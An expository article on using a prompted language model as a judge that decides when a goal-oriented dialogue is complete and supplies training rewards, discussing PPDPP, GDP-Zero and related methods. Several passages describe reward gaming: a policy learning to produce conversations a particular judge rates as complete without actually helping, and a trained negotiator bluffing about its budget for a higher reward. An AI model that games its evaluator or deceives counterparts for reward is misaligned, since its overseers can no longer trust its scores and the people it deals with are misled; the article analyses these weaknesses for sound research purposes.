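# Using a prompted language model to judge whether a dialogue has reached its goal, and to reward training

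## What the method does and where it came from

Some conversational programs are meant to achieve a result for the person they talk to. A tutoring program should leave a student able to translate a sentence they could not translate before, and a support program should leave a distressed person better able to cope. Researchers call these conversations goal-oriented or proactive dialogues, because the program has to steer the conversation as well as respond to it. Since 2023, several research groups have used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to judge whether a conversation has reached its goal. They show the model the conversation, ask it a multiple-choice question about the outcome, collect several answers, convert them to numbers and take the average. They use the average to decide whether the conversation is finished, and as the reward when they train the program.

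A restaurant-booking program doesn't need a language model to judge success, because a line of code can compare the booking's fields, such as place and price, with what the customer asked for. Emotional support can't be checked this way, because the transcript contains only sentences, and whether "I suppose I could talk to her" means the problem is resolved is a matter of interpretation. As Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, success in these conversations is subjective, whether it depends on what a student learned or how much a patient's distress eased.

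It would be hard for people to judge the transcripts during training because there are so many decisions to make. Deng and colleagues trained their system, PPDPP, on 1,000 practice conversations of up to eight turns each, and every turn required a decision on whether the goal had been reached. One training run could therefore require as many as 8,000 readings, and training would have to pause for each one.

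### The parts of the training loop

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a choice and receives a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the program so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely. The procedure cannot use a written comment such as "the patient seems calmer" until someone converts it into a number.

The component being trained is usually a smaller model, called the policy, which chooses each move but does not write the sentences. It reads the conversation so far and picks the next move from a fixed list, such as asking a question, offering a suggestion or reflecting the person's feelings back. A turn consists of one move, the sentence that carries it out and the other party's reply. An episode is a whole practice conversation. Training takes more conversations than real patients and students would sit through, so a language model called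 the simulated user plays their part. Another language model, the judge, reads the conversation and answers whether it has reached its goal. Each answer is called a verdict.

Temperature controls how a language model chooses each word after assigning a probability to every possible next word. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, so the same input almost always gives the same output. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and above 1 the less likely words come up more often than their assigned probabilities would imply. A judge at temperature 0 therefore almost always gives the same verdict on a conversation, so asking it ten times adds little. With the temperature above 0, ten calls may return a mixture of verdicts.

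### One turn of PPDPP

In the emotional support task, the policy is RoBERTa-large, a language model far smaller than ChatGPT. It receives the conversation so far and selects one of eight support strategies, such as "reflection of feelings". A lookup table turns the strategy into a plain instruction, here for the therapist to acknowledge the patient's feelings about the situation.

The instruction goes to a second model, which plays the therapist. It also receives a description of its role and the conversation so far, and writes one short sentence that follows the instruction. A third model then replies as the patient. Its prompt contains the types of emotion and problem from a real case in the dataset, but not the strategy that the policy chose, so the simulated patient can react only to what the therapist says, as a person would.

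Then the judge reads the whole exchange, including the newest reply, and picks one of four statements about the patient, which run from feeling worse to having the issue solved. In the main experiments the therapist, the patient and the judge were all the same version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) under different prompts. Deng and colleagues set the two role-players to temperature 0 and the judge to 1.1, and they sampled the judge ten times. The score is the average:

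$$v_t = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathcal{M}_r\big(\mathrm{LLM}_{rwd}(p_{rwd};\ u_1^{sys}, u_1^{usr}, \ldots, u_t^{sys}, u_t^{usr};\ \tau)\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the score after turn $t$, $l$ is the number of verdicts sampled to compute it, and $i$ indexes those verdicts. $\mathrm{LLM}_{rwd}$ is the judge, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The judge's input is the prompt $p_{rwd}$, which contains the question and the permitted answers, followed by everything the agent ($u^{sys}$) and the simulated user ($u^{usr}$) have said up to turn $t$. $\mathcal{M}_r$ maps each verbal verdict to a number. If $l$ is 5, and three verdicts are that the patient feels better (0.5 each) and two are that the issue has been solved (1.0 each), the score is 3.5 divided by 5, or 0.7.

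The loop compares this score with a threshold, $\epsilon$. If the score is at or above the threshold, the goal counts as completed and the episode stops. If the score is below it and turns remain, the conversation continues and the policy picks another move. If the score is still below the threshold after the eighth turn, the episode has failed. When an episode ends, whether in success or failure, the policy receives the last score as its reward. For each turn that leaves the conversation unfinished, it receives a small penalty.

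The same score decides when the conversation ends and sets the policy's reward, so an error in it affects both. If the judge marks the goal as reached when the patient has only become polite (a false completion), the loop rewards the policy and ends the conversation, so the policy can't learn from what would have happened next. A missed completion keeps a finished conversation going and penalizes the policy for the extra turns.

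In deployment, the policy picks a move, the language model puts it into words, and a real person replies. The agent runs without the judge, score or threshold, so it has no way to register success. Deng and colleagues use the judge again for evaluation, where the trained agent talks to the simulated user on test cases. They report the average number of turns and the success rate, which is the share of conversations that the judge rates as complete within eight turns. The same judge therefore supplies the training rewards and determines the test results. A policy that has learned to produce conversations that this particular judge rates as complete will score well whether or not it has learned to help people, and the success rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

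### One answer as a reward

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had already published the idea of taking a training reward directly from a prompted language model, in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They were addressing a different problem, which was that people often know what behaviour they want, such as a "versatile" negotiator, but cannot write it down as a formula. They let the user describe the objective in words or give a few examples, and had GPT-3 judge whether an agent's behaviour fitted.

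The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, the outcome of the latest episode as text, and a question asking whether that outcome satisfies the objective. GPT-3 answered once, at temperature 0. In the negotiation task and a bargaining game, a small program searched the answer for "Yes" or "No" and converted it to a reward of 1 or 0. If the program found neither word, training skipped the episode.

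The researchers tested the method on three tasks: the Ultimatum Game, in which the agent accepts or rejects a proposed split of money; two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma; and *DealOrNoDeal*, in which two agents negotiate how to divide books, hats and balls. They had an exact rule for each objective, which they used only for evaluation. A "stubborn" negotiator, for instance, keeps repeating the same proposal. GPT-3's labels agreed with the rule 91% of the time in the Ultimatum Game, 61% in the matrix games and 90% in the negotiation. Agents trained on those labels behaved as the rule required in 90%, 88% and 80% of cases, compared with 67%, 54% and 33% for the comparison agents, an average lead of 35 points. The comparison agents in the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation were trained using a small classifier that had learned from the same handful of examples, and those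 in the matrix games using GPT-3 without any mention of the objective. In the negotiation, even agents trained on the exact rule reached only 84%.

Label accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the agent. In the matrix games, a judge that was right 61% of the time produced agents that were right 88% of the time, because an agent needs to learn only one good outcome while the judge has to identify all of them. An agent can also be worse than the accuracy of its labels suggests. For the "versatile" style, the small classifier labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but only by answering "no" 96% of the time, and an agent that is almost never rewarded has little to learn from. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, labelling accuracy fell by 15% on average and the accuracy of the trained agents by 49%.

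It is unclear how far these results carry over to real conversation. The exact rules that made the checking possible also mean that a program could have judged most of these cases without a language model. The negotiators in *DealOrNoDeal* exchanged coded moves, such as a proposal of one book and two hats, so the judge never had to interpret a sentence. A pilot study comes closer to the real problem. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, some inventing their own ("polite", "ambitious"), and labeled three example negotiations yes or no, with a short explanation. Agents trained from those prompts were rated 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching the chosen style, against 1.56 for agents trained with the labels reversed. The gap is large, but agents trained to do the opposite of what the user wants are a weak baseline.

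Kwon and colleagues acknowledged that their yes-or-no reward is a limitation, because a negotiation that nearly shows the desired style earns the same 0 as one that shows no trace of it. They suggested using the probabilities that the model assigns to each word as a graded signal. PPDPP obtained a graded signal differently, by building on a system that involved no training.

### Ten answers as an estimate

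Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, used a dataset of 300 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. They first tried to train a model on these conversations to predict the persuader's next move, but its accuracy never rose above 25%. Persuaders act differently in the same situation, and nobody can say which of them was right. So they gave up on training and built GDP-Zero, which plans each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue.

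The planning method is Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from programs that play Go. GDP-Zero considers seven possible moves, among them a logical appeal, an emotional appeal and an outright request for a donation. It tries out sequences of moves in simulation, with ChatGPT playing both sides, and spends more of its effort on sequences that have gone well. At each point $s$ in the tree it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

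$$Q(s,a) + c_p\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c_p$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with a good record, and the second favours moves that the search has neglected. When the search arrives at a point it has not visited before, it estimates the value $v$ of the conversation there, adds one to the counts along the path, and shifts each $Q$ on the path by $(v-Q)/N$, which keeps $Q$ a running average. After ten such simulations GDP-Zero plays the move it has tried most often.

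Tree search is harder in conversation than in Go because the same move can draw many different replies. One unusual reply stored in the tree would distort everything below it, so GDP-Zero stores only the sequence of moves. It rewrites the sentences when it revisits a point, keeping up to three versions at each.

The estimate of $v$ is the step that matters for the later history. The system adds a line to the conversation in which the persuader asks whether the other person would be interested in donating, then samples the simulated user's reply ten times at temperature 1.1. Each reply comes with one of five labels, scored from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation, and $v$ is the average score. In Yu and colleagues' worked example, five neutral replies, two positive ones and one donation average 0.25. Unlike the yes-or-no answer in *Reward Design with Language Models*, this average can show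 that a conversation is going somewhat well.

To test whether the planning helped with real people, Yu and colleagues ran three chatbots on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected 40 completed surveys for GDP-Zero, 35 for ChatGPT without the search, and 36 for RAP, an earlier system with hand-written rules for choosing moves. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave GDP-Zero 4.30 for raising their intention to donate, against 3.77 for plain ChatGPT and 4.08 for RAP. They also rated it more convincing (4.38, against 4.10 and 4.11) and less manipulative (2.29, against 2.96 and 2.64). The probability of actually donating was 0.79 for GDP-Zero, 0.73 for ChatGPT and 0.72 for RAP, and Yu and colleagues marked no significant difference between them. The study suggests that an averaged score from a simulated user can guide a program towards replies that real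 people rate as more persuasive, but the evidence is limited to one charity and some 35 to 40 people per system.

The search is also slow for a live chat. It took around 35 seconds per reply with ten simulations and 740 seconds with fifty.

### The two ideas together

PPDPP uses the model's answers as a training reward, as Kwon and colleagues did, and computes the reward by averaging graded answers, as GDP-Zero did. The link to GDP-Zero is easier to document, because Deng and colleagues cite it and use the same settings, ten samples at temperature 1.1. They do not cite Kwon and colleagues' *Reward Design with Language Models*, so the two groups may have reached the idea independently. Deng and colleagues also relate their work to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2022 to make a chat model less harmful. In that method, a model states a preference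 about a single response, whereas in PPDPP it judges whether a conversation of several turns has reached its goal.

PPDPP also changed who judges whether the dialogue has reached its goal. In GDP-Zero, the simulated user reports its own inclination. This is sensible enough for a donation, where the goal is a certain answer from the user, but it would work badly in tutoring, because a student who is asked "have you got it now?" may say yes and be wrong. PPDPP uses a judge outside the dialogue, which reads the transcript and can check the student's Italian against the exercise. The drawback is that the reward then depends on how well the judge reads the transcript.

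The threshold was also new. A training loop needs a rule for when an episode ends, so someone must choose the score at which a dialogue counts as having reached its goal. Neither predecessor had needed a threshold, because a search only has to rank the available moves, and the ranking is the same whether or not a score of 0.25 counts as success.

PPDPP also runs its simulations during training, so the finished agent needs only one quick decision from a small model before each reply. ICL-AIF, a rival method, replays each new conversation several times to improve its strategy. Deng and colleagues estimate that it uses about six times as many tokens as PPDPP (tokens are the word fragments that providers count to bill for a model's use).

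Both branches have continued. In *DialogXpert*, Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues again use one frozen model as agent, user and judge, and the judge's rewards train a small network to choose among moves that the language model proposes. Their judge also receives a running record of the user's emotions, so the reward reflects the tone of the exchange as well as progress on the task. In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again use search without training. They simulate conversations through to the end and give each solved one a reward of 1 minus 0.001 per turn, which is close to the old yes-or-no reward.

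A more recent criticism, from *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), is that planners in this tradition have trained against simulated users who give in too easily, so a high success rate may reflect the users' softness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested several systems against an ordinary simulated user and a harder one. With the harder user, the success rate of a planner built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 67.7% to 61.6% in persuasion and from 43.1% to 31.5% in price bargaining, but rose slightly in emotional support, from 96.9% to 98.0%.

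## Writing the question, the answer options and their scores

A judge makes mistakes, and training on its verdicts passes those mistakes on to the policy. Before writing a question for a judge, a designer should check whether a program could determine the outcome instead. For example, Deng and colleagues used a judge to train PPDPP on three tasks, including price negotiation, but more recent work has trained negotiators without a judge.

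### Outcomes that a program can compute

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy goods from a simulated seller. The buyer has a private budget, and the seller has a private cost below which it may not sell. Each reply has three parts: reasoning that the other side never sees, the words addressed to the other side, and a tag that contains one of five moves, such as an offer to buy at a stated price or an acceptance. The tag makes a judge unnecessary. Once an acceptance appears, a few lines of code read the price and compute the reward:

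$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

Here $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price. With a budget of 50 dollars, a cost of 30 and a deal at 35, the buyer keeps 15 of the 20 dollars between cost and budget and gets a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0 if the buyer pays the whole budget or ends without a deal. In some training cases the cost is higher than the budget, so any deal gives a negative reward and the buyer does best to walk away. A malformed reply or an offer above the budget ends the episode with a reward of −1.

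Training raised the average reward on 128 held-out products from 0.01 to 0.77. The best untrained model compared, gpt-5.4 with high reasoning effort, reached 0.40. The buyer exceeded its budget in 0.10% of cases after training, down from 10.35%. These figures depend only on the prices and limits, so a lenient judge could not have inflated them.

However, the formula measures only the price. In a sample negotiation over a beauty product, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller gave in, and the bluff earned a high reward. A designer who wants an honest negotiator has to measure honesty separately, which probably means using a language model judge again, because honesty depends on what the negotiator says.

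Customer service offers another kind of computable outcome. Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, built a training environment called ToolWOZ, in which an agent helps a simulated customer find and book restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions by sending structured requests (API calls) to a real database. Each conversation has a list of correct calls drawn up in advance, and the reward is the share of them that the agent makes, so three out of four earns 0.75. A call comes off the list once the agent has made it, so repeating it earns nothing. The researchers had found that adding up rewards encouraged agents to make too many calls. They also considered rewarding every turn, but rejected this as too resource-intensive because it would have required costly annotation or a language-model judge.

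They used the reward to pick out successful conversations and trained the agent on those. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the share of test conversations in which the agent made every correct call rose from 34% to 59%. The measure doesn't account for how the agent treated the customer, but that may be acceptable for a booking.

Whether a program can compute the outcome depends partly on how the dialogue is designed. PPDPP's buyer and seller bargain in ordinary sentences, so something has to decide whether "let's meet at 15" closes the sale. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring tags, which is easy when language models play both sides. Tags don't solve the problem for emotional support. A simulated patient could end each reply with a tag such as "solved", but that tag would be a language model's opinion of the conversation, so the simulated patient would be acting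 as the judge.

### PPDPP's three questions

Deng and colleagues gave PPDPP's three judge prompts the same layout. Each prompt starts with an instruction describing the task, followed by a list of the only sentences the judge may reply with, and then the conversation. It ends with a question and the word "Answer:" for the judge to complete.

In negotiation, the question is "Have they reached a deal?" and the model can answer either that they have reached a deal at a certain price or that they have not. This is the only one of the three prompts with worked examples. In the first, the buyer suggests meeting in the middle at 15 dollars, the seller agrees, and the correct answer is a deal at 15. In the second, the buyer asks whether the seller can go lower, the seller offers to sell for 15, and the correct answer is no deal.

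Every turn ends with the simulated user's reply, and in this task the simulated user is the seller, so the judge will often see a transcript that ends with a new offer the buyer hasn't yet answered. The second example matters because a careless reader could mistake that offer for an agreement, particularly if it sounds friendly.

The yes-or-no verdict establishes only that the parties have agreed. A buyer who accepts the asking price has also reached a deal, so Deng and colleagues measure the quality of the deal with the sale-to-list ratio:

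$$\mathrm{SL} = \frac{\text{deal price} - \text{seller's target price}}{\text{buyer's target price} - \text{seller's target price}}$$

The seller's target is the listed price. In one sample case, the seller lists a used mattress at 150 dollars and the buyer hopes to pay 135. A deal at 140 would score (140 − 150) / (135 − 150) = 0.67, meaning the buyer would get two-thirds of the discount it wanted. PPDPP's buyer paid 137.50, a ratio of 0.83, while buyers using two rival methods paid 138 (0.80) and 145 (0.33). In evaluation, a failed negotiation counts as 0, the same as a purchase at the full listed price.

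This ratio resembles the reward that Liu and colleagues used, but the two formulas assign 0 and 1 to different prices. PPDPP gives 0 for the listed price and 1 for the buyer's target. The newer formula gives 0 for the buyer's limit and 1 for the lowest price the seller could accept. For example, the beauty product was listed at 70 dollars, and the buyer before training quickly went to its limit of 56, which scored 0 under the newer formula. If 56 is entered as the buyer's target in the sale-to-list ratio, the same purchase scores 1. The trained buyer's price of 30 would then score 2.86, because the ratio has no upper cap.

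The choice of score also affects what the policy learns. When Deng and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate human negotiators, it reached a deal in 66% of test cases, with an average ratio of 0.23. Reinforcement learning with the ratio as the reward raised the average to 0.34 but lowered the deal rate to 61%, because some sellers refuse to deal with a buyer that presses harder for a discount.

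For emotional support, the judge answers "Has the Patient's issue been solved?" by choosing among four sentences. Three begin with "No" and add that the patient feels worse, the same or better. The fourth states that the issue has been solved. The prompt also names the type of emotion and the type of problem, such as fear about a job crisis.

These options combine two scales. The first three describe feelings and the last describes the problem, and the two need not move together. Someone who is about to lose a job may feel much calmer after a good conversation and still be about to lose the job. In PPDPP's own sample conversation on this subject, the therapist acknowledges the patient's distress, offers reassurance and promises that they will find ways to cope. The patient replies that this is comforting and that they are "ready to work on finding ways to cope". The system counted the conversation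 as complete at that point, after three turns. Of the four sentences, "feels better" fits the reply best, but none of them describes a person who is willing to begin and has not yet begun. (Whether a run of "feels better" verdicts is enough to end a conversation depends on the threshold.)

In tutoring, the judge must say whether the student has correctly translated a given English sentence into Italian. Its options are that the student made an incorrect translation, did not try, translated only a part correctly, or translated the whole sentence correctly. This is the most concrete of the three questions because the evidence is an Italian sentence in the transcript, but the wording leaves two cases unclear. One is a student who makes a mistake in the second turn and corrects it in the fifth, who fits both the first option and the last. Asking about the student's latest attempt would resolve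 this. The other is a student who copies the answer from the teacher. The teacher's prompt forbids giving the answer away, but the judge's prompt doesn't include that rule, so a judge that follows its instructions would mark the copied sentence as a success.

The tutoring prompt also relies on the judge's own knowledge of Italian, because it contains the English sentence but no correct translation. If the prompt supplied one, the judge would only have to compare translations, and current models seem to do this kind of task well. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 very hard exam questions, each with another model's answer and the verified correct one, and asked whether that model's answer was right. The judges were correct 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers treated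 the judges' own verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed.

The same test also compared a bare instruction with a long prompt that contained detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Accuracy barely changed, but accepting wrong answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the bare instruction and 52.4% with the long prompt. In a dialogue system, accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a false completion, and rejecting a right one corresponds to a missed completion. If the result carries over, spelling out what "solved" requires may reduce false completions but increase missed ones, leaving the total number of errors about the same.

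### Asking about the user or as the user

PPDPP's judge reads the conversation as an outsider, whereas GDP-Zero's model answers the question about donating as the person being persuaded. Yu and colleagues show the model a sample conversation in which each of that person's replies begins with a label, such as "neutral" or "positive reaction", and the model starts its own reply with one of the same labels.

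*Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents UDP, a planner that adapts its strategy to the kind of person it is talking to. On the same persuasion task, its judge answers a question from an outsider's point of view, "Has the Persuadee agreed to donate to the charity?", by choosing refused, neutral, positive or agree.

The two questions can give different results on the same transcript. Suppose a person has listened with interest, asked sensible questions and decided to give, but nobody has yet asked them for money. An outsider judging whether they have agreed to donate could answer "positive" at most. The question in GDP-Zero reveals this willingness because it includes the request that the persuader has not made. That suits a search through possible moves, which depends on predicting where a conversation is heading. It works less well as a stopping rule, since the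 system could record a success even though nobody made the request in the real conversation.

Having the model answer as the user has other weaknesses. The model must guess at a private state of mind, and a model that tends to be agreeable will make the person it plays agreeable too. The system also counts a promise to donate as a donation. In the sample conversation that Yu and colleagues put in the prompt, a person who says they would give one dollar is labelled "donate". UDP's question has the same problem, because an outsider reading the transcript sees only the same words. Where people actually make payments, a payment record would be better evidence than either answer.

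An outsider can also miss progress that the user does not put into words. He and colleagues tested existing planners with simulated patients of different personalities. With PPDPP's planner, 87.9% of conversations with extraverted patients counted as successful, against 60.9% with introverted ones. With ProCoT, which prompts a language model to reason about its next strategy, the figures were 72.7% and 25.0%. They conclude that the planners fail to adapt to the person. They may well be right, but they had included extraversion because it affects how clearly people express themselves. A judge that recognises improvement only when the patient says so would produce a gap in the same direction, even if the therapist helped both groups equally. Separating the two explanations would require another measure of the simulated patient's state, such as asking the patient at the end.

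### Turning the options into numbers

Each system attaches a number to every option before averaging. The judge never sees these numbers.

| System and task | Options and their values |
|---|---|
| GDP-Zero, persuasion | no donation −1; negative reaction −0.5; neutral 0; positive reaction 0.5; donation 1 |
| PPDPP, negotiation | no deal −1; deal 1 (the sale-to-list ratio then measures the deal) |
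| PPDPP, emotional support | worse −1; same −0.5; better 0.5; solved 1 |
| PPDPP, tutoring | incorrect −1; did not try −0.5; partly correct 0.5; fully correct 1 |
| UDP, persuasion | refused −1; neutral −0.5; positive 0.1; agree 1 |
| UDP, emotional support | worse −1; same −0.5; better 0.1; accepted 1; solved 1 |

Most people would accept the order of the options, with "solved" above "better" and "better" above "same". The distances between their scores are harder to justify. PPDPP makes the step from "same" to "better" twice as large as the step from "better" to "solved" (1.0 against 0.5), though nothing in a conversation shows that it is. In UDP the first step is 0.6 and the second 0.9, so most of the credit for moving from "same" to "solved" comes from finishing. GDP-Zero spaces its options evenly, which is also a choice.

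These distances would hardly matter if the judge gave one verdict per conversation, because any numbers in the right order would rank the conversations in the same way. Averaging changes this. Write $p_k$ for the share of verdicts that fall on option $k$, and $m_k$ for the number attached to that option. The score is then

$$v = \sum_k p_k\, m_k$$

and the distances determine how many verdicts of one kind it takes to offset a verdict of another. Take one conversation that receives ten verdicts of "better", and a second that receives six of "solved" and four of "same". PPDPP's mapping gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the first conversation went better. UDP's mapping gives them 0.1 and 0.4, so the second did. The judge has said exactly the same thing in both cases, and a policy in training would learn to prefer different conversations. Only a change that stretches or shifts the whole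 scale evenly, such as doubling every number, is certain to keep the ranking of the averages.

In tutoring, even the order of the scores is open to dispute. PPDPP scores an incorrect translation (−1) below no attempt (−0.5). As a measure of how close the student is to the goal, this seems backwards, because an attempt gives the teacher something to work with. Correcting a mistake is one of the five moves PPDPP's tutoring policy can choose, and it is useless until the student makes one. If a lesson fails, the policy gets a lower reward when the student ended on a mistake than when the student never tried.

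GDP-Zero and PPDPP also score "no change" differently. GDP-Zero gives 0 for a neutral reaction, whereas PPDPP gives −0.5 when the patient feels the same. PPDPP therefore penalizes the agent when a conversation achieves nothing, which is reasonable if the therapist was supposed to help.

UDP's extra option in emotional support, "accepted", raises a different problem. It is worth 1, the same as "solved", so it adds a second way to earn full marks. The word could mean that the patient has come to terms with a situation that cannot be changed, which would often be a good outcome, as with a bereavement, where there is nothing to solve. It could also mean that the patient accepts the therapist's suggestion, which is a much weaker outcome, since the patient can agree to try something in one polite sentence. He and colleagues also changed the question to "What's the Patient's current emotional state?",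 which fits "worse", "same" and "better" more naturally than PPDPP's question does, although "solved" is not really an emotional state.

Any average also discards information about how the verdicts were spread. Under PPDPP's mapping, four verdicts of "solved" and six of "better" give (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.7. Eight of "solved" and two of "same" give (8 × 1 − 2 × 0.5) / 10, which is also 0.7. In the first case, every verdict is that the patient has improved, and the only difference is how much. In the second, two of the ten verdicts are that the patient has not improved, which may mean that the transcript is ambiguous or that the judge has misread it. UDP's mapping gives the two cases different averages, 0.46 and 0.70, but it produces ties for other sets of verdicts. Ties are hard to avoid because ten verdicts can fall on four options in 286 different ways, and PPDPP's scores allow only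 41 different averages.

The practical remedy is to save the count for each option along with the average. This takes no extra work, and a designer can use the counts to look for split verdicts or to work out what a different mapping would have given without calling the judge again. A training run would still have to restart under the new mapping, because the old scores have already shaped the policy and determined where its conversations ended.

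### Words or numbers for the judge

A designer could skip the mapping and ask the judge directly for a number, such as a rating of the patient's progress from 0 to 10. Two studies from 2026 show how this can go wrong, although neither compares verbal and numerical options.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings coincide and falls if they scatter or if one group is consistently higher. The correlation was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. These differences are modest, and the order varied with the kind of item. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, agreement was highest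 on the 0-to-10 scale.

More worryingly, changing the rating scale changed the judgements themselves on open-ended material, which is closer to a counselling session. If a model judged each item the same way regardless of scale, its ratings on the three scales would match after rescaling. For toxic language they nearly did, with an average correlation of 0.95. For MT-Bench, which is open-ended, the average was 0.74, and for the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, it was 0.48.

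Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the position of zero on the scale matters too. Their ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7 to compare them with human ones. Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the problems occurred on the scale from −3 to 3, where judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because the models treated 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence belongs at −3, so a judge that gives it 0 places it halfway up the scale.

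Every mapping in the table above is centred on zero. Asking the judge to reply with those numbers would risk the same misreading, since a patient who "feels the same" sounds like a 0 but PPDPP scores that answer as −0.5. The judge avoids this problem because it sees only the sentences. This seems a good reason to keep the numbers out of the prompt, but it is an inference from a study of numerical scales.

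The closest thing to direct evidence for using words comes from the same study's longer prompts, which described what each main point on the scale meant and added more examples. For toxicity, these prompts raised agreement with the human ratings from 0.910 to 0.941 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) and reduced the problem with the centred scale. For sentiment, they made almost no difference, and agreement stayed at about 0.96. Descriptions therefore seem to help when people disagree about what the scale means, which they did more often for toxicity than for sentiment. The question "Has the patient's issue been solved?" is probably closer to toxicity in this respect. However, the study can't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the extra examples. It also tested only single sentences, whereas a dialogue judge has to follow a change over several turns.

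### Replies that match no option

PPDPP's prompts tell the judge to reply only with one of the listed sentences, but it may not comply, and its temperature of 1.1 makes unusual wording more likely. It may answer that the patient "seems somewhat relieved, though the underlying issue remains". This answer is sensible but isn't on the list, so the program that converts answers to scores has no number to assign. Kwon and colleagues, whose judge gave a single yes or no, skipped the training episode if neither word appeared. Deng and colleagues give no rule for this case.

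An example in their paper, which contains a misprint, shows how much the treatment of an unreadable reply can affect the score. The example averages five samples to get 0.7 but lists only four replies, three of "feels better" and one of "solved". A second "solved" has evidently dropped out of the list. If the fifth reply had been unreadable instead, dropping it would give 2.5 divided by 4, or 0.625, and counting it as zero would give 2.5 divided by 5, or 0.5. Asking the judge again would give 0.7 if the new reply was "solved", 0.6 if it was "feels better" and 0.4 if it was "feels the same".

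Counting unreadable replies as zero is the easiest of these options to program but the hardest to defend. Zero means "neutral" in GDP-Zero's mapping, but in PPDPP's it lies between "same" and "better" and corresponds to no option. If a share $q$ of the replies is unreadable and the rest average $\bar{v}$, the score becomes $(1-q)\,\bar{v}$. This moves every score towards zero, so good conversations look worse than they are and bad ones look better. With a fifth of the replies unreadable, a conversation in which all the others are "solved" scores only 0.8. PPDPP's rules for negotiation and tutoring require a score of 1.0 for completion, so a single unreadable reply counted as zero would keep a finished conversation going.

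Dropping the reply and asking again both avoid this pull. They have the same expected result, because each estimates the average over replies that match an option. Asking again requires another call to the judge, while dropping the reply leaves fewer verdicts and so a noisier average.

Both have a subtler fault if the judge answers outside the list more often on some conversations than on others, or more often when it leans towards one answer. A judge is perhaps most likely to write its own sentence, as in the reply about the relieved patient, when the patient's state falls between two options. If the program discards those replies, the remaining verdicts make the judge look more decisive than it was. It is sensible to record the unmatched replies and read some of them, because many similar replies mean that the list lacks an option.

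A program that searches replies for key phrases can misread them, and PPDPP's options make this mistake easy. "They have not reached a deal" contains "reached a deal", so a search for that phrase would find an agreement in both answers. A search for "solved" would give full marks to "the issue has not been solved". In tutoring, "correctly translated" occurs in the options for both partial and complete success. A program should therefore compare whole sentences, or ask for the verdict in a fixed format. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked their judges for a JSON object, a text format that programs can read reliably, and accepted "true" and "false" regardless of capitalization. They also cite earlier research in which such formats tended to worsen open-ended reasoning but preserve or improve performance on classification, which includes choosing from a short list.

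A penalty works well for a malformed move, but it would be the wrong response to a malformed verdict. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer −1 for breaking the format, and the buyer could learn to avoid the mistake because it was the model in training. PPDPP's judge does not learn, so a −1 for its stray sentence would go into the score and then into the policy's reward, penalizing the policy for an error it did not make.

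## How many verdicts to sample, and what averaging removes

PPDPP's training loop samples ten verdicts per turn, although sampling one would take less compute. Whether the other nine justify the extra compute depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes, because averaging reduces random error but not consistent error.

### The arithmetic of an average

Take an emotional support conversation on which the judge, asked again and again, would answer "solved" 40% of the time and "feels better" 60% of the time. Under PPDPP's mapping, the long-run average is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This is the judge's expected answer, $\mu$, and the score $v$ is an estimate of it. A single verdict always misses, because it is either 0.3 too high or 0.2 too low. The usual measure of the size of such misses is the standard deviation:

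$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.3^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2^2} = 0.245$$

The average of $l$ separate verdicts has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{l}$, which is 0.077 for ten verdicts. With ten, about two scores in three will land between 0.65 and 0.75. Halving the standard deviation to 0.039 takes four times as many verdicts, or forty.

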